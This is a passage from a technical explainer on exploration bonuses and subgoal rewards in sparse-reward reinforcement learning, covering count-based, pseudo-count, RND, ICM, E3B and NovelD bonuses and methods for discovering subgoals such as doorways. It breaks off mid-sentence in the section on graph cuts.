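# Exploration Bonuses and Subgoal Rewards for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning: When They Help and When They Mislead

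## Why do agents need extra rewards when the task reward is rare?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The agent acts in an environment, such as a maze, a video game or a simulated robot. At each time step, it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which gives the probability of each available action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to bring in more reward.

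Many tasks break naturally into episodes, such as single games or trips through a maze. The return is the total reward from a given moment onwards, usually with later rewards discounted: R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the twentieth step adds only about 0.135 to the return. In an exercise from Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a robot receives +1 for escaping from a maze and nothing otherwise, with no discount, and its escapes never improve. Every escape has a return of 1 however long it takes, so the robot has no incentive to escape faster, whereas discounting would give faster escapes a higher return.

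The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state if it keeps following its policy. A value function gives the value of every state. Most algorithms learn an estimate of this function from experience, then favour actions that lead to states with high estimated values.

The task reward is the reward the designer actually cares about. In chess, it would be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. A reward like this is sparse, meaning it is zero on almost every step. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) defines a task as sparse when only a tiny, nonzero fraction of the possible transitions between states gives more than the usual base reward.

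A task with sparser rewards is not always harder, though. Molinghen and Lenaerts built a small map with 101 transitions, 3 of them rewarding, and then deleted up to four of the unrewarded ones. This raised the fraction of rewarding transitions, but agents moving at random reached the exit less often because the deletions had removed useful routes. The difficulty comes from long stretches of necessary steps without feedback.

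### A chain of twenty steps

At the start of training, the agent knows nothing about the task, so it has to try things. The simplest way is to act at random some or all of the time. A common method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) classes such methods as undirected exploration because they don't use what the agent has already seen or missed.

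Suppose an agent must get through a chain of twenty steps, choosing left or right at each one. The correct direction varies from step to step. A correct move takes the agent one step further, a wrong move sends it back to the start, and only reaching the end gives a reward. Until the agent first gets that reward, it has no reason to value one state over another, so it chooses at random. It will make twenty correct choices in a row about once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 attempts, with an average attempt lasting two moves.

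Moerland and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks*, derive the same exponential growth for a chain where a wrong move ends the episode. In their experiments, ε-greedy exploration learned nothing even on the shortest chain they tried. But when the correct action was the same at every step, ε-greedy solved the problem, because a neural network readily outputs the same action at every step. The exponential growth therefore applies only if learning the correct action at one step doesn't help with the next.

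Measured limits fit the arithmetic fairly well. In a similar chain, *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that purely random actions solved lengths up to 11 within 5,000 episodes, while ε-greedy solved lengths only up to 8. Before the first reward there is nothing to exploit, so ε-greedy's greedy moves are wasted.

Suppose the agent also gets a small subgoal reward, an added reward for arriving at an intermediate state on the way to the goal, when it reaches step 10. Random choices reach step 10 about once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. Once the agent has learned the way there, finding the goal from step 10 takes about another 1,024. The total is about 2,048 attempts instead of 1,048,576, or roughly 500 times fewer, not counting the extra attempts it takes to learn from each discovery.

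This assumes that the agent masters the first half before it begins on the second. If it gets through the first half with probability p, the second search takes 1,024/p attempts. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 picks the wrong direction one time in twenty even after learning the route, so it reaches step 10 on about 60 per cent of attempts and needs about 1,700 attempts for the second half. An agent that found step 10 once but learned nothing from it still has p = 1/1,024, so it again needs about a million attempts.

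Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober (2026), in *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that chooses subgoals at the edge of the region it knows. It favours those it has already practised, so that it consolidates a route before extending it. In tests in narrow hallways, where a slip to the side undoes progress, the agent learned to reach the main goal in all ten training runs.

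Subgoal rewards also help when the agent does not search randomly. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) analyses value iteration, which repeatedly sweeps over all states and updates each value from those of the states that can follow it. In a four-by-four grid with a reward only at the goal, it took eight sweeps before the values led from the start to the goal. With two rewarded subgoals on the way, it took three. The reduction is far smaller than in the chain because value iteration examines every state on every sweep and does not have to find the reward by chance. In both cases, the work required depends on the distance to the nearest reward. The proofs rely on the important assumption that the agent can collect each subgoal only once per episode.

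### Where the added reward can come from

Someone had to know that step 10 in the chain was worth marking. Natural candidates for marking are bottlenecks, small sets of states that all or most routes to the goal pass through, such as a doorway between two rooms. But a designer who can list the bottlenecks already knows much of the solution. Researchers are therefore interested in added rewards that a program can compute for itself, from two main sources.

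One kind of extra reward, the novelty bonus, is based on how often the agent has visited each state. The program counts the visits and gives a bonus that shrinks as the count rises. This requires no knowledge of the task, and the bonus is available from the first step, before the agent has found any task reward. In the chain, it would favour each new step because the agent had rarely been there. An episodic bonus clears its memory at the start of every episode, so a familiar room earns a bonus again. The weakness of both is that novel states aren't always useful. Moerland and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps circling a room because each angle offers a new view.

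The other source is a learned value function. If the agent estimates that one state will lead to more future reward than another, moving to the better state looks like progress, and the program can reward it immediately. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the value function as an example of a basis for such rewards in potential-based shaping, a form of added reward that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Value estimates can also help to pick subgoals, as in the method of Sotirchos and colleagues.

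An agent learns values from reward, so before it first receives the task reward, its estimates hold no information about where the goal is. Molinghen and Lenaerts found a similar problem in a cooperative grid game where agents must block lasers for one another and earn nothing for getting past them. Two algorithms designed to exploit subgoals, HAVEN and MASER, which picks its subgoals by expected return, did no better there than a standard method without subgoals. When the researchers removed the unrewarded bottlenecks, both algorithms completed the task. Molinghen and Lenaerts suspect that such methods implicitly need subgoals that are already rewarded. If so, they would be weakest in the tasks where they are needed.

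### Three ways an added reward can fail

Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding subgoals. They argue that a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because one rewarded for captures might learn to take pieces and still lose the game. Two other dangers look similar but have different causes.

The chess case has a changed optimum, meaning that the added reward alters which policy is best. This can easily happen in the chain too. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 every time it reaches step 10, reaching the end gives a reward of 1 and finishes the episode, and a wrong move returns the agent to the start. The agent can then walk to step 10, make a wrong move on purpose, and walk back, collecting a reward every eleven moves. With γ = 0.99, this loop has a return of about 8.7, while finishing the chain has a return of about 1.7. Looping is the best policy for the reward the agent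 received, so a better learning algorithm would only find it sooner. If step 10 gives its reward only once per episode, repeating the loop earns nothing more.

Zhai and colleagues saw what is probably the same failure in a small Pacman game, where a win earned a reward of 10 and a loss −10. Adding 1 for each food pellet raised the win rate after 500 training episodes from 0.1 to 33 per cent. Adding another 1 for every step survived cut it to 1.9 per cent. After 2,500 episodes, the win rate was 12.9 per cent with the survival reward and 98.4 per cent without it. The agent dodged the ghost instead of eating. Before discounting, surviving ten extra steps earned as much as winning, so a long evasion could earn more than a quick win. However, the win rate was still rising at the end, so slow learning may explain part of the gap.

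Stalled learning is a different problem, in which the best policy stays the same but training settles on another one. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) demonstrates this with an invisible path that the agent must find by probing and then remember. Success earns a reward of 1. One version added a penalty of 1/128 for every step off the path, in episodes of at most 128 steps. By the paper's analysis, this leaves the best policy unchanged. Without the penalty, five types of network with memory succeeded in 14 to 20 per cent of test episodes. With it, all five ended at zero. Until an agent finds the goal, probing only lowers its reward, and the quickest way to limit the loss is to stop probing. An episodic bonus restored learning in all five, which is good evidence that the obstacle was exploration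 and that the goal was still worth reaching.

Finally, an added reward can fail because it carries no information about the task. Malegaonkar and colleagues tested this too, by giving the agent a tiny reward for re-entering tiles it already knew. Success fell to between 2 and 7 per cent in the same five networks. A reward given equally often, but for progress along the path, raised success to between 26 and 75 per cent. The frequency of an added reward is therefore not enough to predict whether it will help.

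Automatic bonuses can also reward an agent for observations that teach it nothing. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) examines rewards for surprise, which give the agent a bonus when it sees something it had thought unlikely. A display that flickers at random keeps triggering this reward even when the agent knows the exact odds.

These failures can overlap. The bonus for familiar tiles was uninformative and learning stalled, but the bonus was too small to change the best policy. Even an agent that collected it forever would gain a return of about 0.16, compared with 1 for immediate success. In another task, an uninformative bonus might also be large enough to change the best policy. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that bonuses that never fade can do this, and argue for ones that shrink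 to zero as the agent comes to understand its surroundings.

### Keeping score

An agent in training maximises the sum of task reward and added reward, but that sum is a poor guide to whether the added reward helped. In the chain, the looping agent's total is five times that of the agent that finishes, even though the looping agent earns no task reward. Totals from different reward designs also can't be compared with each other, because they are in different units. The Pacman comparison works because Zhai and colleagues scored all their designs by the share of games won.

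*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) formalizes this separation between the designer's objective reward and the agent's own reward. The optimal reward problem is to choose the agent's reward so that the designer's is as high as possible. This somewhat weakens Sutton and Barto's advice, because giving the agent exactly the task reward is only one of many candidate solutions, and it may be a bad one for an agent that would need a million attempts to see that reward once.

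When task reward is scarce, coverage, the number of different states an agent visits, can be an equally misleading substitute. On the invisible path, Malegaonkar and colleagues also trained a network with no memory, and an episodic bonus lowered its success rate from about 6 per cent to almost nothing. Such an agent could keep visiting new tiles but could not remember which ones were safe.

The task reward has to include everything the designer cares about, including speed. Zhai and colleagues found that when several routes lead to the goal, subgoal rewards greatly reduce the computation needed to learn a successful policy, but the agent does not always take the shortest route. A longer route would lower the discounted task return but leave the count of successes unchanged.

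## How does a novelty bonus turn visit counts into reward?

The simplest novelty bonus needs only a table of visit counts, one for each state. Whenever the agent enters a state, the program adds 1 to that state's count, N, and gives the agent a bonus of β/√N. The constant β sets the size of the bonus relative to the task reward. The first visit earns β, the fourth earns β/2, and the hundredth earns β/10.

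| Visit number N | Bonus for this visit | Total so far | 2β√N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00β | 1.0β | 2β |
| 4 | 0.50β | 2.8β | 4β |
| 100 | 0.10β | 18.6β | 20β |
| 10,000 | 0.01β | 198.5β | 200β |

The bonus for each visit shrinks towards zero, but the undiscounted total grows without limit. The sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is close to the area under the curve 1/√x between 0 and n, which is 2√n. So the total bonus from n visits to one state is roughly 2β√n.

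The agent's next decision depends on the discounted return from now on, which shrinks as visits accumulate. At γ = 0.99, an agent that could stay in a new state and collect its bonus on every step would have a return of about 16β. After 10,000 visits, the same behaviour would have a return of only about β. A fixed reward of β per step would give a return of 100β at both times. A count bonus is therefore less likely than a fixed subgoal reward to trap an agent in a loop permanently.

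The square root comes from statistics. The uncertainty of an average of N noisy measurements shrinks as 1/√N, so the bonus is proportional to how wrong the agent may still be about a state. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a method by Strehl and Littman that adds the bonus to the equation for the value of a state:

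V(x) = maxₐ [ R̂(x,a) + γ E V(x′) + β/√N(x,a) ]

Here R̂(x,a) is the average task reward the agent has received for taking action a in state x, E V(x′) is the expected value of the next state, and visits are counted separately for each state-action pair. If the agent has gone left 100 times and right 4 times from some state, the two bonuses are 0.1β and 0.5β. Because the value of the next state includes later bonuses, an untried action raises the value of every state that leads to it. The agent can therefore plan a route to unfamiliar places, which ε-greedy exploration cannot do.

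A bonus that shrinks faster than β/√N loses this method's guarantee of near-optimal behaviour. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus of β/N or less can provide it, whatever the value of β. Over 10,000 visits to a state, a bonus of β/N adds up to 9.8β, compared with 198.5β for β/√N.

### Counting screens that never repeat

A table of visit counts is no use when almost every state is new. Two video game screens may differ only in the position of one car, but the table would give each its own entry, and nearly every count would be 1. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the table with a density model, which estimates how probable each screen is from the screens the agent has seen so far. It can give a fairly high probability to a new screen that resembles old ones.

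The pseudo-count is the number of visits that would explain how the model reacts to one more sighting. Let ρ be the probability the model gives to a state now, and ρ′ the probability it would give after seeing that state once more. If the model were simply counting, with a pseudo-count N̂ for this state out of n̂ observations in total, then

ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1).

The first equation gives n̂ = N̂/ρ. Substituting this into the second and solving for N̂ gives

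N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

Suppose the agent has seen a state 3 times in 10 observations, and the model's probability for each state is its observed frequency. Then ρ = 3/10 and ρ′ = 4/11. The numerator is 3/10 × 7/11 = 21/110 and the denominator is 4/11 − 3/10 = 7/110, so N̂ = 3, which matches the actual visit count.

The formula is more useful when the model generalizes. For example, an agent might encounter two screens it has never seen. The first resembles many earlier screens, and one sighting would raise the model's probability for it from 0.010 to 0.012, giving a pseudo-count of about 4.9. The second resembles none of them, and one sighting would raise its probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, giving a pseudo-count of 0.01. In their Atari experiments, Bellemare and colleagues used a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is about 0.02 for the first screen and 0.35 for the second.

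One test of pseudo-counts used Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. The agent waited for 250,000 frames, moved up for another 250,000, and then repeated both phases. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings. By the end, the chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these true counts, and the ratio between the two pseudo-counts was also wrong. However, the rarer event still had the lower pseudo-count, which is the main thing a bonus needs.

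The density model must not lower a state's probability after seeing it, or the pseudo-count will be negative. It must also learn more slowly over time, roughly as 1/n, for pseudo-counts to be comparable with real counts. A model that still changes a lot after each sighting will keep producing low counts. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which used a neural network as the density model, notes that the theory requires a decaying learning rate. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) argues that such requirements make these pseudo-counts hard to implement and sensitive to the network's design and settings.

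### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) uses two neural networks instead of a density model (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*). The target network has fixed random weights, so it always turns the same observation x into the same arbitrary list of numbers, f(x). The predictor network is trained to output that list.

At each step, both networks process the agent's observation x. The bonus is the squared distance between their outputs, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖², where f̂ is the predictor. The program then trains the predictor on the observations the agent has collected, which reduces its error on these and similar observations. The bonus is therefore smaller when the agent returns to a familiar place.

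The error is lower for familiar observations because the target's outputs are arbitrary. The predictor gets them right only where it has trained on the same observation or a similar one. Burda and colleagues tested this by training a predictor on handwritten digits, using many images of zeros and a varying number of images of another digit while keeping the total fixed. The error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit increased.

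In principle, a powerful enough learning method could copy the target network exactly, and the bonus would then vanish everywhere, even in places the agent had never visited. Standard training did not generalize that far in the digit test. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus spiked when an agent first picked up a torch. The same episode had smaller spikes at rare events that the agent had already experienced several times.

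RND also needs its inputs and bonus to stay on a consistent scale. The target network cannot adapt to its data, so if the observations vary too little, its outputs carry little information about them. Burda and colleagues therefore normalize each part of the observation using its running mean and standard deviation. They also divide the bonus by a running estimate of how much its returns vary, because prediction errors can differ greatly between games and between stages of training.

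Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the method a theoretical basis in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*. They prove that, for infinitely wide networks trained to completion, the expected squared error is proportional to the disagreement within an ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. This disagreement is greater on inputs unlike the training data.

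In this idealized case, the error is zero for every observation in the training data, whether the agent has seen it once or a thousand times. If the error declines gradually over repeated visits to exactly the same state, that is presumably because training is unfinished. RND therefore measures familiarity but doesn't really count visits. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* that the rate at which the bonus falls is not well defined, because it depends on how the network happens to learn.

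One way to estimate visit counts is to train a predictor on random targets. Each time the agent visits a state, the program draws a new target from a normal distribution with a fixed mean and variance σ². After n visits, the best prediction is the average of the n draws, and its expected squared distance from the true mean is σ²/n. If the predictor fits its training data well, this squared distance can be used to estimate n. Lobel and colleagues apply the same principle to coin flips. The average of n flips, each scored +1 or −1, has an expected square of 1/n. Taking the square root of either estimate gives the familiar bonus proportional to 1/√n.

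### Errors in predicting the next state

Another kind of bonus also uses prediction error, but its predictor takes the current state and the agent's action and predicts what comes next. In the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), from *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), it predicts features of the next state instead of every pixel. These features come from an inverse model, a network trained to predict which action the agent took between two successive states. This training encourages the features to keep whatever the agent's actions affect and drop the rest. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, write the bonus as ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², where φ(s′) is the list of features of the next state and φ̂(s′) is the prediction.

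This formula looks almost identical to RND's, but it measures how poorly the agent predicts the results of its actions. A new room where everything behaves as expected may produce a small error, so the agent gets little reward for finding it. The error for a coin toss stays large even when the toss is familiar, because if the outcomes are 0 and 1, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25 on every toss. RND avoids this because its target has only one correct answer for each observation, although a stream of observations that never repeat can still keep its error high.

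Burda and colleagues compared the two bonuses by changing only what the predictor had to predict. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the next-state bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so the agent could never be sure which room it would land in.

One answer is to reward learning progress, which is how much the prediction error falls after a new observation. For the coin toss, this is zero once the agent knows the odds. But Burda and colleagues consider such measures computationally demanding and hard to scale up. Bellemare and colleagues also object to one version, information gain, which measures how far an observation shifts the agent's beliefs. They prove that, for a broad class of density models, information gain is never more than 1/N̂. By Kolter and Ng's result, a bonus proportional to it therefore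 shrinks too fast to guarantee near-optimal exploration.

### When lifelong novelty runs out

Counts, pseudo-counts and RND normally accumulate over the whole of training, so the bonuses they produce are lifelong. These bonuses should eventually fade so that the agent ends up pursuing the task reward, but they can fade too early. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues point out in *Never Give Up* that once a state is no longer novel, the agent has no incentive to return to it, even if it could still learn from going back.

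If an agent has entered a hall 10,000 times without opening one of its doors, entering the hall now earns 0.01β. The room behind the door would earn the full β, but the agent can't learn this from a bonus that counts only states until it has gone through. If the agent no longer has a reason to enter the hall, it may never try the door. Strehl and Littman's method avoids this problem by also counting the actions taken in each state, but RND and most other bonuses for large environments score only the state.

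A mismatch in learning speeds makes the problem worse. Bellemare and colleagues found that their density model learned much faster than the agent's value function, so a bonus could disappear before the agent had learned the route it was meant to encourage. An experiment by Burda and colleagues fits this explanation. They ran more copies of the game to give the policy more experience per update, but trained the predictor on the same amount of data so that the bonus faded at the same rate. Policies with more experience scored higher. Burda and colleagues describe the temporary rewards as stepping stones to nearby novel states, which the policy has to learn to use while they last.

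A lifelong bonus can also fail when the environment changes between episodes. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, trained agents to cross a series of rooms with lava for walls, using bonuses for visiting new map positions. A lifelong bonus gave an average reward of 0.99 with a single map, but only 0.02 with ten. Once the agent had used up the bonus for the top-left corner, it had no reason to look there on another map, even if the goal was there. An episodic bonus gave 0.78 with ten maps and 0.87 when every map was new.

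### Two episodic bonuses: E3B and NovelD

The simplest episodic bonus rewards a state only on its first visit in an episode. This again fails if no two observations are the same. Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, give the example of a household robot whose camera picks up moving trees and a clock. Every image is new, so the robot would earn the bonus for standing still. Their method, E3B, replaces exact counts with a measure of how different a state is from those already seen in the episode:

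b(sₜ) = φ(sₜ)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(sₜ), where C = Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ + λI

The feature vector φ comes from an inverse model, as in ICM. The sum covers all earlier states in the episode, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that keeps C invertible. C resets to λI at the start of each episode.

If each state has its own feature, set to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, E3B reduces to counting. With λ = 1, the first three visits to a state earn bonuses of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. When states share features, a visit to one state also lowers the bonus for states with similar features, and the bonus is largest in the feature directions the agent has explored least. For example, if λ is still 1 and the agent has seen the features (1, 0) three times, C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Seeing (1, 0) again earns 0.25, seeing (0, 1) earns 1, and seeing the mixture (0.6, 0.8) earns 0.36/4 +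 0.64 = 0.73.

NovelD rewards crossing from familiar territory into unfamiliar territory. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BeBold*, presented an early version of it to solve a problem with ordinary count bonuses. When several corridors lead away from the start, the longest offers the largest total bonus, so the agent keeps returning to it until the bonus runs out. If two corridors are long, the agent may alternate between them and neglect a third. BeBold rewards only the increase in novelty from one state to the next, so the length of a corridor matters much less. NovelD's general formula is

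b(s, s′) = max[w(s′) − αw(s), 0] × 1[Nₑ(s′) = 1]

where w is lifelong novelty as measured by RND, α is a constant, and Nₑ is the number of visits in the current episode. The last factor is 1 on the first visit of the episode and 0 afterwards.

With α = 1 and w = 1/N, a step from a state with a count of 100 to one with a count of 1 earns 0.99, while a step from 100 to 80 earns 0.0025. Stepping back to a more visited state earns nothing, because the formula replaces negative values with zero. Without the first-visit factor, the agent could step back and forth across the boundary and collect a bonus each time it returned to the less visited side. That factor depends on episodic counts. When Henaff and colleagues removed these counts from NovelD and two similar methods in a grid-world task in 2022, all three failed to learn.

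E3B has no lifelong memory apart from its learned features, so the agent can earn a full bonus again for a familiar room in the next episode. NovelD still depends on RND, so its faded novelty does not return when Nₑ is cleared. Malegaonkar and colleagues note that E3B gives a graded reward at every step, while NovelD concentrates its reward on a few transitions.

Because an episodic bonus clears its memory between episodes, it can't steer the agent away from places it explored in earlier ones. Suppose the agent can cross only one of M corridors in an episode, and only one contains the task reward. The episodic bonus is the same for every corridor in every episode, so an agent that settles on one has a 1/M chance of having chosen correctly. A lifelong bonus would fade in that corridor and send the agent to the others. Henaff and colleagues (2023) multiplied the two bonuses, which worked well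 in both the corridor and the changing-map tasks. Adding them helped much less, probably because the lifelong part shrinks during training until the episodic part dominates. *Never Give Up* also multiplies them, but keeps the lifelong factor at 1 or above, so its bonus lasts throughout training.

### The assumption behind novelty bonuses

All these bonuses rely on the assumption that states the agent has rarely seen are useful for the task. The formulas don't refer to the task, so whether the assumption holds depends on the environment. It often holds in Montezuma's Revenge, because the agent must collect keys and pass obstacles to reach new rooms. Burda and colleagues found that an agent trained on the RND bonus alone consistently reached more than half of the rooms on the first level.

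Under the count formula, visiting one state 400 times earns a total of about 39β, while visiting four states 100 times each earns about 74β. Spreading the visits over four states nearly doubles the total, even if those states are meaningless. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* proves a related result for a machine with two modes. One mode reveals whether an alarm will ever ring, then leaves a display switched off. The other keeps the display showing random digits and colours. Over any period of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the count bonus chooses the random display and gives up the information about the alarm.

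The assumption also depends on what the program counts. In the lava rooms, Henaff and colleagues tried counting the game's text messages instead of map positions. The lifelong bonus then worked even when every map was new, with an average reward of 0.99. Unlike a position in the top-left corner, a message that a door has opened signals progress on any map. By choosing to count messages, the designer gave the program some knowledge of the task.

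Even in Montezuma's Revenge, novelty and progress can conflict. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To get through the last two doors, the agent must leave two easier ones closed, although opening them would bring an immediate task reward. Burda and colleagues found that the RND bonus for saving the keys was too small to make up for the lost reward, and the agent only rarely found the right strategy by chance.

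## How can an agent find its own subgoals from where it has been?

A novelty bonus is largest for the states an agent has seen least. Early methods for finding subgoals instead looked for states that the agent repeatedly passed through on its way to the goal.

A standard test is a grid of two rooms joined by a single doorway. The agent starts in the left room, and the only reward is 1 for reaching a corner of the right room. The doorway is a bottleneck, and an agent that moves at random seldom gets through it because nearly every move leads to another square of the same room. An agent that can go straight to the doorway can easily reach both rooms, so the doorway is a useful subgoal. The agent has to identify it from a record of its own movements.

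### Counting visits on successful paths

An agent can find subgoals better by counting how many of its paths pass through each state than by counting total visits. McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through the Discovery of Useful Subgoals*, found that total visits work poorly in the two-room grid, because the agent spends most of its time wandering inside the rooms and very little in the doorway. Suppose an agent makes ten successful trips, crossing the doorway once on each, and on four of them it crosses a certain square in the left room five times. That square has 20 visits and the doorway has 10. Counted once per path, the square has 4 and the doorway still has 10.

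Such counts are noisy, and they take no account of failed attempts. Diverse density is a score that is high for states that lie on every successful path and on no unsuccessful one. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of how agents can learn reusable skills, write it as

DD(s) = ∏ P(s ∈ τ⁺) × ∏ [1 − P(s ∈ τ⁻)]

The first product runs over the successful paths τ⁺ and the second over the failures τ⁻. P(s ∈ τ) is the probability that path τ includes state s. McGovern and Barto calculate it from distances, so a path that only passes near s still gets some probability. Suppose the agent has three successes and two failures, and P is 0.9 for a path through the state and 0.1 for any other path. A doorway on all the successes and neither failure scores 0.9⁵, about 0.59. A square on two of the successes and one of the failures scores 0.9³ × 0.1²,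 about 0.007.

The program recalculates the scores after every episode. Early peaks are unreliable, so it makes a state a subgoal only if that state repeatedly scores highest. In 30 runs on the two-room grid, it most often chose squares near the doorway. It added the subgoal at around the twentieth episode, and from then on the agent reached the goal in far fewer steps than an agent without one. This test used only successful paths, so it did not measure the value of failed ones.

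The formula scores the start and the goal as highly as the doorway, because they lie on every successful path. McGovern and Barto therefore exclude the states around both, but this would also exclude a doorway right next to the goal. The formula also gives low scores to equally good alternatives. If four successful runs split evenly between two doors, each door scores 0.9² × 0.1², or about 0.008, whereas a single door used in all four would score 0.66. And if the agent gets through the doorway but runs out of time, that failure cuts the doorway's score by a factor of ten.

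Visit records are also less reliable when actions fail at random. In *Subgoal Discovery Using a Free Energy Paradigm and State Aggregations*, Mesbah, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) made a third of all actions fail, and visit counts then pointed to the wrong states. Their own method compares what the agent has learned about a square with an average over the surrounding squares. The average is a poor guide near a doorway, because neighbouring squares require different moves. The method found the doorway of a two-room grid by episode 40. But Mesbah and colleagues did not test whether the subgoals sped up learning, and their agents were penalised for every step and collision, so the reward was not sparse.

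The most serious limitation of diverse density is that the agent must reach the goal several times before it can compare successful paths. In the chain of twenty steps, a subgoal found after the first success would come too late to help the agent find the goal.

### From a doorway to a skill

Once a program has found the doorway, it can teach the agent a skill for getting there. The usual formal version is called an option. It consists of a set of states where the agent may start the skill, a policy to follow, and a rule for stopping. McGovern and Barto's program builds one as follows:

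1. It searches the saved paths for the doorway and collects the states the agent passed through shortly before reaching it. These become the starting states.
2. It sets up a separate subgoal reward of −1 per step and 0 on arrival, which makes the shortest route the best one.
3. It trains the option's policy on the saved paths, without any new steps in the grid.
4. It ends the option when the agent reaches the doorway or leaves the starting states.

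The agent can now choose between its four ordinary moves and the option "go to the doorway". The subgoal reward trains only the option's policy, while the task reward still determines when the agent uses the option. The agent therefore gains nothing by collecting the subgoal reward repeatedly, unlike in the chain, where the reward for step 10 was part of the main total.

An option can also speed up learning from a success. If the doorway is ten steps away, a single update can carry its value back to the state where the option began, while one-step updates would have to carry it back one state at a time.

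To find out where the gain came from, McGovern and Barto gave another agent the same practice on the route to the doorway but stored the results in its main value function, without creating an option. It learned almost as fast as the agent with the option, so most of the benefit on the original task came from knowing a good route. The option itself mattered when they moved the goal to another corner and made the agent's moves less reliable. Agents that kept their old options learned much faster than agents starting from scratch, while agents that kept their old values did drastically worse. The old values still led towards the old goal, but the old options remained useful because the way to the doorway had not changed.

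### Finding the doorway before the first success

A doorway is also a place where the agent moves from familiar squares to unfamiliar ones, and a program can detect this without any reward. *Using Relative Novelty to Identify Useful Temporal Abstractions in Reinforcement Learning* (Şimşek and Barto, 2004) defines the novelty of a set of states as 1/√n, where n is their average number of visits so far in the episode. A state's relative novelty is the novelty of that state and those that follow it, divided by the novelty of the states before it. The experiments used seven steps in each direction.

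For example, suppose the agent has wandered around the left room until it has visited the last seven squares an average of nine times each, giving them a novelty of 1/3. It then goes through the doorway into squares it has not yet visited in this episode, which have a novelty of 1, so the doorway's relative novelty is 3. A square in the middle of the left room, with equally familiar squares before and after it, has a relative novelty of 1. An ordinary novelty bonus would reward every new square in the right room, but relative novelty singles out the doorway.

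In random walks through the two-room grid, the doorway scored above 2 on 7.1 per cent of visits, compared with 0.56 per cent for other squares. A single high score is therefore weak evidence. Under Şimşek and Barto's settings, a state with 100 visits needs at least seven high scores to become a subgoal. The doorway would get about seven on average, and another square fewer than one. The rule is strict because it treats a false alarm as 100 times worse than a miss. Şimşek and Barto argue that arbitrary subgoals do considerable harm because the agent keeps going to them until it learns that they are worthless.

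The program chose the doorway in 25 of 30 runs, and 96 per cent of its subgoals were within two steps of it. This was an easy test, because the random walks used to set the rule came from the same grid. In a six-room grid, only 30 per cent of the subgoals were doorways and another 24 per cent were one step away. Learning was still much faster than without subgoals, so the method can help even when quite a few of its choices are poor.

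Unlike diverse density, relative novelty can supply subgoals before the agent has reached the goal. But it needs several steps before and after a state, so it misses subgoals near the end of an episode. In a taxi task, it found the states where the taxi reaches or picks up the passenger but could not score arrival at the destination. It also relies on exact visit counts, and on familiar and unfamiliar regions looking much the same throughout the environment.

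### Cutting the map in two

A program can also turn the agent's movements into a map, with a point for each state and a line between two points if the agent can move between them in one step. In the two-room grid, the map has two dense clusters joined at the doorway. The program can find the doorway by looking for the way to split the map in two that cuts the fewest lines.

Q-Cut, an early method of this kind, cuts a map of every state the agent has visited. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of states, so ten times as many states take about a thousand times as long. Cutting the whole map can also miss useful shortcuts. If a lift joins two distant parts of a building that corridors also connect, the cut has to cross the corridors too, so the lift does not stand out.

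L-Cut avoids both problems by mapping only the agent's recent path. Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto, in *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning*, used the last 500 moves at most. The program looks for a division into parts A and B with a low value of

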